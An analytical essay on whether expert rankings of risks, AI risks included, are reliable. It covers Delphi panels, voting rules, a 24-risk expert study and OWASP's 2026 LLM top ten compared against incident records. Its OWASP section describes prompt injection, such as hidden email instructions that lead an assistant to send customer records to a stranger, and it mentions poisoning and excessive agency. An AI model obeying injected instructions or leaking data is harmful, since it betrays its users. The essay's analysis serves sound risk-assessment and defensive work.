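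People may have misread the low-probability terms partly because several of the sentences contained double negatives, such as one that called it very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. But the general pattern also held beyond one American campus. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) ran the test in 24 countries and 17 languages, and laypeople again read the statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

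For AI risks, the low end of the probability scale matters most. An expert who calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" may mean 5% or 0.1%, and a reader may take it to mean 30%. Two panels can also use the same word for different probabilities, or different words for the same one, so comparing their words can make them seem to agree more or less than they do. AI panels could easily adopt what Budescu (2016) recommended for the IPCC, which was to attach probability ranges to its words and let authors narrow them where the evidence allows, for example to "likely (65%–75%)".

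### Learning or conformity in Delphi rounds

A Delphi panel is meant to clear up misunderstandings between rounds, and its members' ratings usually converge. The ratings may converge because members learn from each other or because they follow the majority.

Barrios, Guilera and colleagues (2020), in *Consensus in the Delphi method*, analysed five Delphi studies in which 628 mental health professionals took part in both the second and third rounds. In the second round, participants judged whether each of 160 to 184 aspects of daily functioning was relevant to assessing or treating people with schizophrenia. In the third, they saw their earlier answer and the percentage of the panel that had called the aspect relevant before answering again.

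About 89% of the answers stayed the same. Items that at least 75% of the panel had called relevant tended to gain support, while items below that level tended to lose it. Where at least 75% had agreed, the average participant had disagreed with the majority on roughly 12% of the ratings, and switched to the majority view on nearly half of these. Participants who had agreed with the majority moved away from it only about 4% of the time.

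Some of this gap would probably appear without any feedback, even though it looks like conformity. Someone who disagrees with a large majority may have misread the item or answered carelessly, and would often give the majority answer on a second attempt anyway. The CVSS users changed many of their scores without feedback. Barrios and colleagues had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing the percentages, and they acknowledge that their data don't explain why people changed their minds.

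The 75% threshold could make the results harder to repeat. Two panels might start with 73% and 77% support for the same item, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the feedback could then push them further apart. The threshold may also be specific to these studies, because the organisers told participants to keep the final list short, which gave them a reason to drop items with middling support.

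Another approach is to ask people why they changed their scores, as Fish and colleagues (2020) did in three Delphi surveys about which outcomes cancer trials should measure. In *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change*, they report that participants often changed a score after considering the question from someone else's point of view, which is closer to learning than to conforming. Still, people who conform don't always notice or admit it. Fish and colleagues also warn that the format of the feedback and the time between rounds may influence the results, and ask researchers to report both.

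The psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright studied the question through tasks where accuracy can be checked. In their 1996 work, which Barrios and colleagues cite, people changed their opinions less when the feedback consisted of reasons than when it consisted of statistics such as medians. That is a little worrying, because a median shows an expert what others think but not why. But their 1999 review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, found that Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of separate individual judgments in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Some of the convergence therefore seems to be real learning, at least on questions with known answers. Nobody can yet check whether the same is true of severity ratings for AI catastrophes, so a panel should publish its first-round ratings next to its final ones to let readers see whether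 the experts agreed from the start or only after they saw the group's view.

### Ranking with shared evidence

*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001), from Carnegie Mellon University, describes the most careful attempt to make group rankings repeatable. Specialists define the risks and choose the attributes that matter, such as expected deaths and how well science understands the hazard. They then describe every risk on a standard summary sheet. Other people, who may be laypeople or officials, study the sheets, rank the risks alone and discuss them in groups. To test the method, the researchers invented a middle school with 22 health and safety risks.

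*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) reports a test of the method with 218 risk managers. Participants ranked the risks as wholes and also stated how much each attribute mattered. The researchers used those answers to calculate a second ranking, which was reasonably consistent with the first. Individuals and groups also arrived at similar orders, even when they disagreed about which attributes were most important. The method seems to work with laypeople too. In *Ecological Risk Ranking* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2004), 23 members of the public ranked ten hazards in a fictional county, and their agreement grew during the exercise. The researchers suggest that the materials and discussion may have corrected misconceptions.

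Participants agreed less about risks that combine severe consequences with very uncertain likelihoods, the kind that dominates debates about AI. The RAND dissertation *Comparing Homeland Security Risks* (Lundberg, 2013) used the method to rank ten hazards, with pandemic influenza first and cyber-attacks last. The rankings were consistent within and across sessions, but participants agreed least about terrorist nuclear detonations and toxic industrial chemical accidents, which are both risks of this kind. Morgan and colleagues had also found less agreement, and less consistency between the two ways of ranking, for a set of high-variance risks.

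Deliberation seemed to improve the answers. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* compared deliberative rankings with those from a nationally representative survey and found that the deliberative ones were better informed and showed less evidence of bias.

These are the most encouraging results for group ranking, but everyone in an exercise read the same summary sheets. Sharing the sheets makes agreement easier, and if a sheet badly understated a risk, every group would probably rank that risk too low. Statistics on past damage help keep the sheets accurate for hurricanes and traffic accidents. A sheet on an AI takeover would have to rely on experts' estimates, and different experts would write very different sheets. A fair test for AI would have two teams write the sheets independently before two panels rank the risks.

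The Carnegie Mellon researchers argued in a progress report, *Continued Development of Methods* (Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck, 2000), that decision makers need a "thick description" as well as a ranking. This would cover where participants agreed, where they disagreed and which risks were likely to cause problems.

### Merged, split and missing risks

A panel can rank only what is on its list. In *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis*, Konisky (2001) compared 39 rankings of environmental health risks by American federal, state and local bodies, and no two projects used exactly the same list. Minnesota included livestock feedlots, and Arizona included valley fever. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divided outdoor air pollution into three groups, while Vermont treated it as one problem.

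To compare the results, Konisky merged the entries into broader categories and rated each category high, medium or low. One rule gave a merged category the rating of its worst component, and another gave it the average rating of its components. Outdoor air pollution had the second-highest average score under the first rule and the fourth-highest under the second, because projects had often split it into parts with very different ratings. The order also depended on whether categories were ranked by average score or by number of high ratings. Under the first rule, groundwater pollution ranked ninth by average score but thirteenth by number of high ratings.

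Indoor air pollution came first every time, so the top of the ranking was quite stable. But the projects were not fully independent. Most of their lists resembled the EPA's original one, and a 1993 EPA guidebook became a common starting point for later projects. Konisky also points out that a problem may be missing from a list because it lies outside an agency's responsibilities, regardless of how dangerous it is.

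Splitting categories can also change the probabilities that experts give. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) reports five studies of partition dependence, the tendency of probability judgments to move closer to an even split across the categories offered. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias appeared for separate events and for ranges of a continuous quantity. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

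Suppose an expert believes there is a 60% chance that deliberate misuse will cause the next serious AI incident and a 40% chance that an accident will. Suppose also that the expert's stated answer is a weighted average, two thirds this belief and one third an even split across the listed categories. With two categories, the expert gives accidents 43% (⅔ × 40% + ⅓ × 50%). If the organisers divide accidents into three kinds, the even split across four categories gives accidents 75% instead of 50%, and the expert's total for accidents rises to 52%. Accidents then rank above misuse, although the expert has learned nothing.

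This applies most directly when people have to divide a fixed total, such as 100% probability or a budget, among the risks on a list. A panel that rates each risk separately should be less affected. In either case, organisers can check for this by giving half the panel a finer list and comparing the totals.

Splitting one risk into two entries can also change the ranking, and the effect depends on the voting rule. Suppose each of nine committee members names the most important risk, and five choose misuse while four choose loss of control. If the organisers replace misuse with cyber-attacks and biological weapons, its five supporters may divide three to two, and loss of control comes first with four votes. If members may instead tick as many risks as they like, the supporters of misuse can tick both entries, and misuse may take two places in the top ten instead of one.

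### Three voting rules, three orders

The voting rule can change the order even when the list and the opinions stay the same. Suppose nine committee members rank three risks from first to last. Four rank them A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, B, A.

The committee could count first choices only. It could use the Borda count, which gives each risk two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Or it could compare the risks in pairs, choosing from each pair the risk that more members rank higher.

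| Rule | A | B | C | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 4 | 3 | 2 | A, B, C |
| Borda points | 8 | 12 | 7 | B, A, C |
| Pairwise contests won | 0 | 2 | 1 | B, C, A |

A comes first, second or last depending on the voting rule. It has the most first choices, but it loses to both B and C by five votes to four because everyone who doesn't rank it first ranks it last. B beats C by seven to two. Most people would probably call B the consensus choice, but a committee that wants to notice any danger a large minority considers the worst might still have good reason to look at A. The rule should therefore depend on what the ranking is for. If a committee publishes its anonymous ballots, readers can try other rules.

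The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that no voting rule avoids all such problems. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and consistent group ranking. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
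- The group's order of two options depends only on how members rank those two.
- No single member always decides the group's order.

The first two rules in the example both break the second condition. If the committee removes C from the list, C's two supporters switch to B, and B beats A on first choices by five to four. If it removes B instead, C beats A by five to four, although A was ahead of C on Borda points. Only the change in the list causes these rank reversals. Pairwise contests meet the second condition but sometimes give no order. If three members rank the risks A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

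The theorem shows that every rule fails for some possible set of opinions, but a particular committee may not hold that set, so the theorem does not show that group rankings are arbitrary. For example, the nine members' pairwise contests give a consistent order, and when members largely agree, most sensible rules give similar results. The theorem also does not show which rule is best.

The theorem also applies only to rules that use nothing but each member's ranking of the options. If the nine members estimated each risk's expected loss in dollars, the committee could rank the risks by the median estimate. This method falls outside the theorem because the order of two risks would depend on the size of the members' estimates as well as on which risk each member puts higher. Adding or removing a third risk could not reverse that order unless it changed someone's estimates for the other two.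 The estimates might still be inaccurate.

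## How firm is the ranking of 24 AI risks by 272 experts?

Most of these problems occur in the Delphi study of AI risks by Saeri and colleagues, who published enough detail for readers to judge how much the problems matter. The five highest mean ratings are so close that the order of those risks means little. The gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated risks is harder to dismiss.

### How the panel worked

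The researchers recruited experts through email invitations, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI risk and governance. Of the 826 people invited by email or referral, 163 completed the survey, so around 100 of the 272 experts seem to have come through the form and the networks. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do.

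The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) finished all of them. In the later rounds, the survey form already contained each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years:

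| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | at most minor injuries | below $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | moderate to severe injuries | $10,000–$1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1–100 million |
| 4. Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The full rubric has eight more columns, for harms such as environmental damage, loss of privacy and the breakdown of democracy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, one of the research groups behind the study.

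Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The published top five ranks risks by their mean severity in the first scenario, which is the average level weighted by the percentages.

### Five risks within 0.05 points

| Risk | Raters | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
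|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or misalignment (an AI system acting against people's goals). "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack. "Competitive dynamics" refers to companies or states releasing unsafe systems because they are racing each other. "False information" refers to falsehoods that AI systems spread without anyone intending it.

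Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. Even if the experts' individual means for a risk had a standard deviation of only half a point, the average of 80 raters would have a standard error of about 0.06, so a different sample of similar experts could easily reorder the list.

The probabilities of catastrophe differ more. All five intervals include 17.5%, but two risks can differ even when their intervals overlap. A rough calculation from the interval widths, treating the groups of raters as independent, puts the probability for dangerous capabilities 2 to 15 percentage points above that for false information. Compared with competitive dynamics, it could be from 2 points lower to 12 points higher. The data can therefore separate the most probable catastrophe in the table from the least probable, but not most of those ranked next to each other.

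Sorting by this probability also changes the order. Competitive dynamics falls from joint first to fourth of the five, and false information drops out of the top five because at least three risks outside the table have a higher probability than its 12.8%. These are misalignment (about 17%), governance failure (about 14%) and environmental harm (17%, according to the trade publication PPC Land). Under pragmatic mitigations, environmental harm ties with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at 12%, while competitive dynamics drops to 7%, behind at least six other risks.

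The researchers also asked all the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most. If everyone had picked at random, 12.5% would have chosen each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and large-scale disinformation with 22.1%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have picked risks that are prominent outside their own field, or may care about harms the rubric captures poorly. It is hard to tell which from the data, because both the question and the people answering it were different.

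Even the researchers' own summaries list different risks. The paper's executive summary omits competitive dynamics from its list of the highest-severity risks, although that risk ties for first. The University of Queensland's press release about the study, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), includes governance failure among the top priorities, although governance failure is not in the top five by severity or among the five most common concerns.

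### What a mean level hides

Two risks can have the same mean severity and very different expected losses. Suppose a substantial loss is $10 million, a severe one is $1 billion and a catastrophic one is $100 billion, with the lower levels too small to matter. Three invented risks then compare as follows:

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean level | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
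| Risk P | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 3.5 | $0.5 billion |
| Risk Q | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 3.5 | $30.3 billion |
| Risk R | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3.0 | $20.2 billion |

Risk Q has about 60 times the expected loss of risk P. Risk R has 40 times the expected loss of risk P but scores half a point lower than P, a gap ten times as large as the one between first and fifth place in the real study.

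Nearly all the expected loss from risks Q and R comes from the catastrophic level. With these dollar values, ranking by the probability of catastrophe would therefore match ranking by expected loss much more closely than ranking by mean severity does. The severity chart in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View*, on the project's website, sorts by this probability by default.

That order also has a weakness, because the catastrophic level runs from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion, and from a million deaths to human extinction. If a typical catastrophe from one risk were ten times as large as one from another, the first risk would have the greater expected harm even if its probability of catastrophe were 12.8% and the other's were 21.5%. The ratings don't capture such differences because experts couldn't indicate how bad they expected a catastrophe to be.

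Averaging across the panel also hides how much the experts disagreed. An average probability of 20% could mean that every expert said 20%, or that a fifth of them were certain of a catastrophe and the rest ruled it out. The project's website describes the figure as the percentage who "chose Catastrophic", which sounds like a vote, but the experts divided points among the severity levels. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about how much probability to give catastrophic outcomes. They tested for consensus on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, but not on severity, because they judged the usual thresholds unsuitable for probability distributions.

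### Different experts for different risks

Letting experts rate only the risks they know about should make each rating better informed, but it makes the ratings harder to compare. Suppose one group of experts would give misuse a 20% chance of catastrophe and environmental harm 24%, while a second group would give them 10% and 12%. Both groups think environmental harm is more likely to be catastrophic. But if the first group rates only misuse and the second rates only environmental harm, misuse will be published at 20% and environmental harm at 12%, so misuse will rank well above it.

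In the actual study, the groups of experts who rated each risk overlapped, which limits the problem. The numbers of raters for the 24 risks add up to about 2,300, so the average expert claimed knowledge of eight or nine risks. With the study's open data, an analyst could compare two risks using only the experts who rated both, or estimate how high each expert's ratings tend to be and correct for it. Either method would test the ranking better than comparing averages from different groups.

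Small groups also give less precise averages. If opinions vary equally, the interval for a risk with 34 raters is more than twice as wide as for one with 163. Environmental harm, which ties for the highest probability of catastrophe under pragmatic mitigations, has only 34 raters.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The rubric equates very different harms. At the top of the substantial level, 99 casualties are equivalent to a $100 million loss, or about $1 million per casualty. At the top of the severe level, a million deaths are equivalent to a $10 billion loss, or $10,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and say that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

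Experts had to use the highest severity level that applied, so a risk could count as catastrophic by meeting just one criterion. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in an otherwise prosperous future. A pandemic that killed two million people would get the same rating.

The financial scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion, where severe ends, and $100 billion, where catastrophic begins. The researchers originally set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot with six experts because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. They didn't add another level because it would have made the survey more demanding. If an expert thinks there is a 30% chance of a loss in the gap, counting it as catastrophic rather than severe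 raises the expert's mean severity by 0.3 points.

Panellists also apparently read the threshold differently. Two described $20 billion a year as catastrophic and argued that cyberattacks or scams already cost more than that. They may have chosen that figure because it adds up to $100 billion over five years. On that reading, a catastrophe is nearly certain. Someone who pictured a single $100 billion event would give a much lower probability.

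Another panellist asked whether the ratings should measure total harm or only the harm that AI adds. Vasco Grilo raised a similar question in a comment on *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post by Slattery, one of the study's researchers. Grilo wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk, and whether AI might have become associated with dangers that exist anyway. Suppose cybercrime would cost $100 billion over five years without AI and $120 billion with it. The total is catastrophic, but AI adds $20 billion, which falls into the gap in the scale.

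This is probably the most serious problem with the rubric, because it affects some risks much more than others. Unlike misaligned AI systems, cybercrime, inequality and environmental damage existed before AI, so experts who count total harm will move them up the ranking.

### Counting the same disaster twice

Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". These categories are both in the top five, so their rankings may partly reflect the same disaster, and merging them would make room for another risk.

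Separating causes from their effects is even harder. If competition leads a company to rush out an unsafe model, and the model then helps someone carry out a deadly attack, an expert could attribute the deaths to competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, weapons or governance failure. One panellist gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to other harms. Another rated lack of transparency low because its consequences belonged under other risks. Both approaches are reasonable, but a ranking that mixes them partly reflects how experts attribute harm to causes.

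Overlap also means that the probabilities can't be added together. Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If each chance were exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% if the 18 risks were independent, but only 10% if they all described the same event. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability and warn against inferring a high one from their results.

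### A possible pull towards 20%

People who have little idea how to divide 100 points among five levels may start near 20 for each. This tendency, called partition dependence, could have raised the probabilities of catastrophe, but the study did not test this hypothesis.

With the weights from the earlier example (two thirds belief, one third even split), someone who believes a catastrophe has a 5% chance would answer 10%, a belief of 1% would become about 7%, and a belief of 20% would stay at 20%. The twentyfold difference between 1% and 20% would therefore shrink to less than threefold. The risks would keep their order if the pull toward an even split were equally strong for all of them, but knowledge weakens the pull, so it might inflate the least understood risks the most.

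One result fits this explanation. Every risk kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe under pragmatic mitigations. That includes AI welfare, the possible mistreatment of AI systems, even though the rubric had no column for harm to them. But some experts interpreted the AI welfare question as being about harm to humans, and written comments show that some panellists chose their numbers carefully. One gave the two lowest levels only 0.1% for disinformation because it had already led to deaths in Ukraine.

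An analyst could search the open data for experts who put 20 in every box, but a weaker tendency to spread answers evenly would be hard to spot. A better test would give half of a new panel two catastrophic levels instead of one, then compare the two halves' totals for catastrophic outcomes.

### Comparisons that hold up

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge many of these weaknesses, and their design makes several of them easier to examine. They asked each expert for a full distribution because a single rating would have hidden the expert's uncertainty. They also published a selection of written reasons for every risk, and these show that panellists understood the financial threshold differently. They think some imprecision is unavoidable when one scale covers 24 risks.

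They are also careful about the 10% line, at least in the footnotes, where they call it a descriptive reference level and say that small changes to the rubric could move risks across it. They describe the probabilities as summaries of what experts believe, which may not match how often such events happen. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower probabilities, though for much larger catastrophes.

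The main text is less cautious about the 10% line. It says that many risk management frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable, and cites American guidelines on dam safety and tolerable risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the argument without the footnote's warning. PPC Land went further and described 10% as the point at which the law requires action. The panel's answers are a good reason to take these risks seriously, but they can't show that 10% separates acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

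Comparisons between the two scenarios are firmer than most of the ranking, because the same experts rated the same risk on the same scale. Mean severity fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points, and every fall was statistically significant, so the panel expected safeguards to help. The size of the effect is less certain, because experts may have imagined different safeguards, and one panellist suspected that people were just subtracting round numbers. A larger fall also doesn't show that a risk is easier to reduce, since risks with higher initial ratings had further to fall.

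The broad division between high and low risks is also fairly firm. The experts gave six risks less than a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, at least 11 percentage points below dangerous capabilities. This gap is more than three times its standard error, if the intervals for the lower risks are about as wide as those in the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and competitive dynamics also have intervals entirely above 10%. The interval for false information extends to 10% or lower, so its place in the top group depends on ranking by mean severity.

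Three risks rank near the top on every measure: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation. All three are in the top five by mean severity and among the five most common concerns. The experts gave each at least an 18% chance of catastrophe under business as usual and more than 10% under pragmatic mitigations. These measures come from one panel and aren't independent, but their agreement makes it unlikely that the three risks rank high because of the scoring method alone.

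Low rankings are less firm for slow or intangible harms. Saeri and colleagues say experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching a severity threshold than a gradual social change. Overreliance ranked much higher when people could choose their concerns without the rubric. AI welfare has no reliable rank, and the researchers left it out of their main charts.

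## Have committee lists matched what went wrong?

Until 2026, OWASP based its top-ten list for applications that use large language models (LLMs) entirely on practitioners' judgment. The 2026 edition also used a record of incidents, so readers can compare the experts' judgment with what had gone wrong. The two matched on some risks but differed widely on the one in first place.

### A vote checked against incidents

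The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company whose article quotes the list's founder, Steve Wilson. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, to assign them to a risk. The vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project leaders gave the vote more weight because they see the list as a consensus product, and because a single noisy year of incidents could otherwise override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

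Voters ranked prompt injection first. This is input that makes a model behave in ways the developer didn't intend, such as an email with hidden instructions for the AI assistant that reads it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Voters put misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top of the incident record.

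Giving incidents a quarter of the weight can move a risk by a few places. A risk that came tenth in the vote and second on incidents would have a weighted average rank of 8 (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2), close to misinformation's final position of seventh.

The same arithmetic doesn't work for prompt injection, which came first in the vote and eleventh or lower on incidents, so its weighted average rank is at least 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure finished second overall, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells security testing, describes the vote and the incidents as fully agreeing on it. If that risk was second on both, its average is 2 and it should have come first. OWASP must then have combined something other than plain ranks, such as vote totals, where prompt injection could have had a large enough lead to stay first. On plain ranks, any incident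 weight above 10% would have moved prompt injection out of first place, so its position depends heavily on the formula.

### What changed from 2025

| Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals confidential data | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs | 6 | 3 |
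| Supply chain | Outside models, data or software are compromised | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with training data or the model | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Runaway use of computing causes outages or huge bills | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | People or programs act on false output | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | Instructions meant to stay hidden leak out | 7 | 8 |
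| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws affect the search systems that feed documents to a model | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output unchecked | 5 | 10 |

Invicti says excessive agency climbed the most on the list, but by its own figures excessive agency rose three places and unbounded consumption rose four. The ranking SC Media published with OWASP confirms this. Mend.io, another security company, correctly reports the four-place rise in its *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* and attributes it to the practitioners' vote. If that is right, the largest climb came from a change in opinion and owed little to the new data.

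The two editions of OWASP's list have a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. That is a lot of movement for a list that keeps all ten categories, though OWASP renamed one and widened several. OWASP also changed its method between editions, so it is unclear from the ranks how much of the movement reflects changes in the risks themselves.

A fall in rank also doesn't mean that a risk has shrunk. Security engineer Advait Patel told ReversingLabs that improper output handling "dropped because everything above it got more urgent". That may be true, but the ranks would look the same if improper output handling had become less dangerous and the other risks hadn't changed.

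Excessive agency is a clearer case. Invicti and OWASP (2026) both describe strong agreement between the vote and the record, OWASP in an announcement that quotes a supporter from the security company Zenity. The growing number of agents may partly explain this agreement. Jeremy London, a security executive quoted by ReversingLabs, recalls that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, whereas agents were the norm by 2026. More agents will produce more incidents even if each one is as safe as before. A regulator should care about the total number of incidents, but a company deciding about its own agent needs to know how often such agents fail, which requires a count of the agents in use.

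### Is prompt injection rare because defences work?

OWASP attributes prompt injection's low count to a "defense effect". Security teams work hard to block these attacks, so few successful ones reach a public database, and the count understates the danger.

The logic is sound within limits. If attackers make 100,000 attempts of one kind and 0.01% succeed, there are 10 incidents. If they make 100 attempts of another kind and 10% succeed, there are also 10 incidents. But if defences against the first attack weakened until 10% of attempts succeeded, there would be 10,000 incidents of that kind. The underlying risk can therefore be large even when the incident count is low.

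It is also what one would see if practitioners had overrated the risk. The two explanations call for opposite decisions, since a company should keep paying for defences that hold off a serious threat but could cut spending on a threat that hardly exists. Other kinds of evidence could tell them apart:

| Evidence | If defences explain the low count | If voters overrated the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of blocked attacks | Many serious attempts | Few serious attempts |
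| Tests of the same attacks with defences on and off | Much more damage with defences off | Little damage either way |
| Systems with weak defences | Many more incidents per system | Few incidents there too |

The tests would be the most convincing, because the experimenters control the defences and see every result. Incidents at poorly defended companies are harder to interpret, since those companies may also fail to notice attacks. Companies could use logs to check whether attackers are trying, but they would have to agree on what counts as a serious attempt.

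Some evidence fits the defence effect poorly. Companies also work hard to protect confidential data, yet sensitive information disclosure still ranks high in recorded incidents. Laws that require companies to report data breaches might explain the difference, but then the record depends on reporting rules as well as defences. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers' injection techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If so, safeguards elsewhere in the system must be stopping most of the attacks.

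Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio and video as a mostly undefended route. If the defence effect holds, attacks by this route should succeed relatively often, and OWASP could check this by sorting its injection incidents by route. Finding few such incidents would count against the explanation, unless attackers had barely tried the route yet.

The vote does have some basis, however. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo points out in the ReversingLabs article that a model receives instructions and data through the same channel, and that no existing safeguard fully separates them. Every defence lowers the chance of a successful attack but doesn't eliminate it. This is a good reason to expect prompt injection to remain possible, though it doesn't show how often attackers will use it or how much damage they will do.

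Another explanation, which requires neither strong defences nor mistaken voters, is that public reports may leave out the method of attack. Prompt injection is a method, while sensitive information disclosure and misinformation are outcomes. If hidden instructions in an email make an assistant send customer records to a stranger, the case fits both prompt injection and disclosure, but a report may mention only the leak. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a blog post by Eric (2026), describes a diagram in the OWASP document that arranges the ten risks in rings, with ways into a system on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and final impacts at the centre, and a single attack can pass through all three.

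If the classifiers gave each incident one label, and reports tend to describe impacts, incidents that began with risks further out would be counted under the risks at the centre. OWASP could test this by giving each incident every label that applies. If prompt injection then entered the top ten, much of the gap would come from how incidents were labelled. This seems the best place to start, because the project would only need to relabel records it already has.

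### What an incident count misses

Prompt injection's rank could change if many of the 1,075 records that the classifiers could not sort involved it. By comparison, if every incident had one label, the eleventh-largest category could hold at most 603 of the 6,639 incidents. Short, vague reports are probably not a random sample, since a company that has been attacked may have reasons to give few details.

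Classifier errors distort the counts of rare categories most. Suppose 100 of the 6,639 incidents belong to one category, and a classifier finds 80 of them. If it also wrongly assigns 2% of the other 6,539 incidents to that category, it adds about 131 false cases, for a total of 211. That is more than twice the true number, even though the classifier is right about nearly 98% of all incidents. The project could check a random sample by hand to find such errors, then correct the totals.

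Deciding what counts as an incident is also difficult. Vulnerability databases mainly list flaws found in products, whether or not anyone has exploited them. Databases of AI harms depend more on news reports and submitted cases. A false answer from a public chatbot is easy to notice and makes a good news story, whereas a company may deal with an attack on an internal tool without disclosing it. This could partly explain why misinformation ranks high in the record.

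New laws will also affect which failures get reported. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. But Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that the act governs products, not how companies deploy agents. Product flaws may therefore become more visible than deployment mistakes, such as giving an agent too many permissions. If product flaws rise in OWASP's next list, analysts should check whether attacks increased or only reports did.

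Counts also ignore severity, so they have the same weakness as a ranking by likelihood alone. Mend.io writes that, according to the incident record, the most expensive failures have no attacker. Misinformation's high rank can't support this, because it reflects how often such failures occur, not how much they cost. A record of losses would allow a ranking by total damage, though the few largest cases would dominate it.

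Harms that have never happened leave no incidents to count. As with the database leak in the opening example, a few quiet years are only weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if a catastrophe had a 63% chance of happening each year, there would be a 5% chance of three years without one. Giving more weight to incidents would therefore push such risks down a list just because they haven't happened. This matters less for OWASP's list, which covers security flaws in everyday applications, than for rankings that include weapons or loss of control.

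The OWASP comparison doesn't test foresight either, because the practitioners voted after many of the incidents had happened. OWASP quotes Wilson as saying that the project tested "community expertise against thousands of real-world incidents", but some of that expertise presumably came from the incidents. A better test would compare the 2025 edition, dated 18 November 2024, only with later incidents. That edition ranked misinformation ninth and excessive agency sixth, which both now look low, and sensitive information disclosure second, which looks about right.

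### Pandemics on lists made before Covid-19

Rankings of other risks go back further, so it is possible to compare them with later events. Covid-19 is the obvious case, but people remember this case because the lists seemed to fail. A fair check has to include the other risks on each list, as well as other years.

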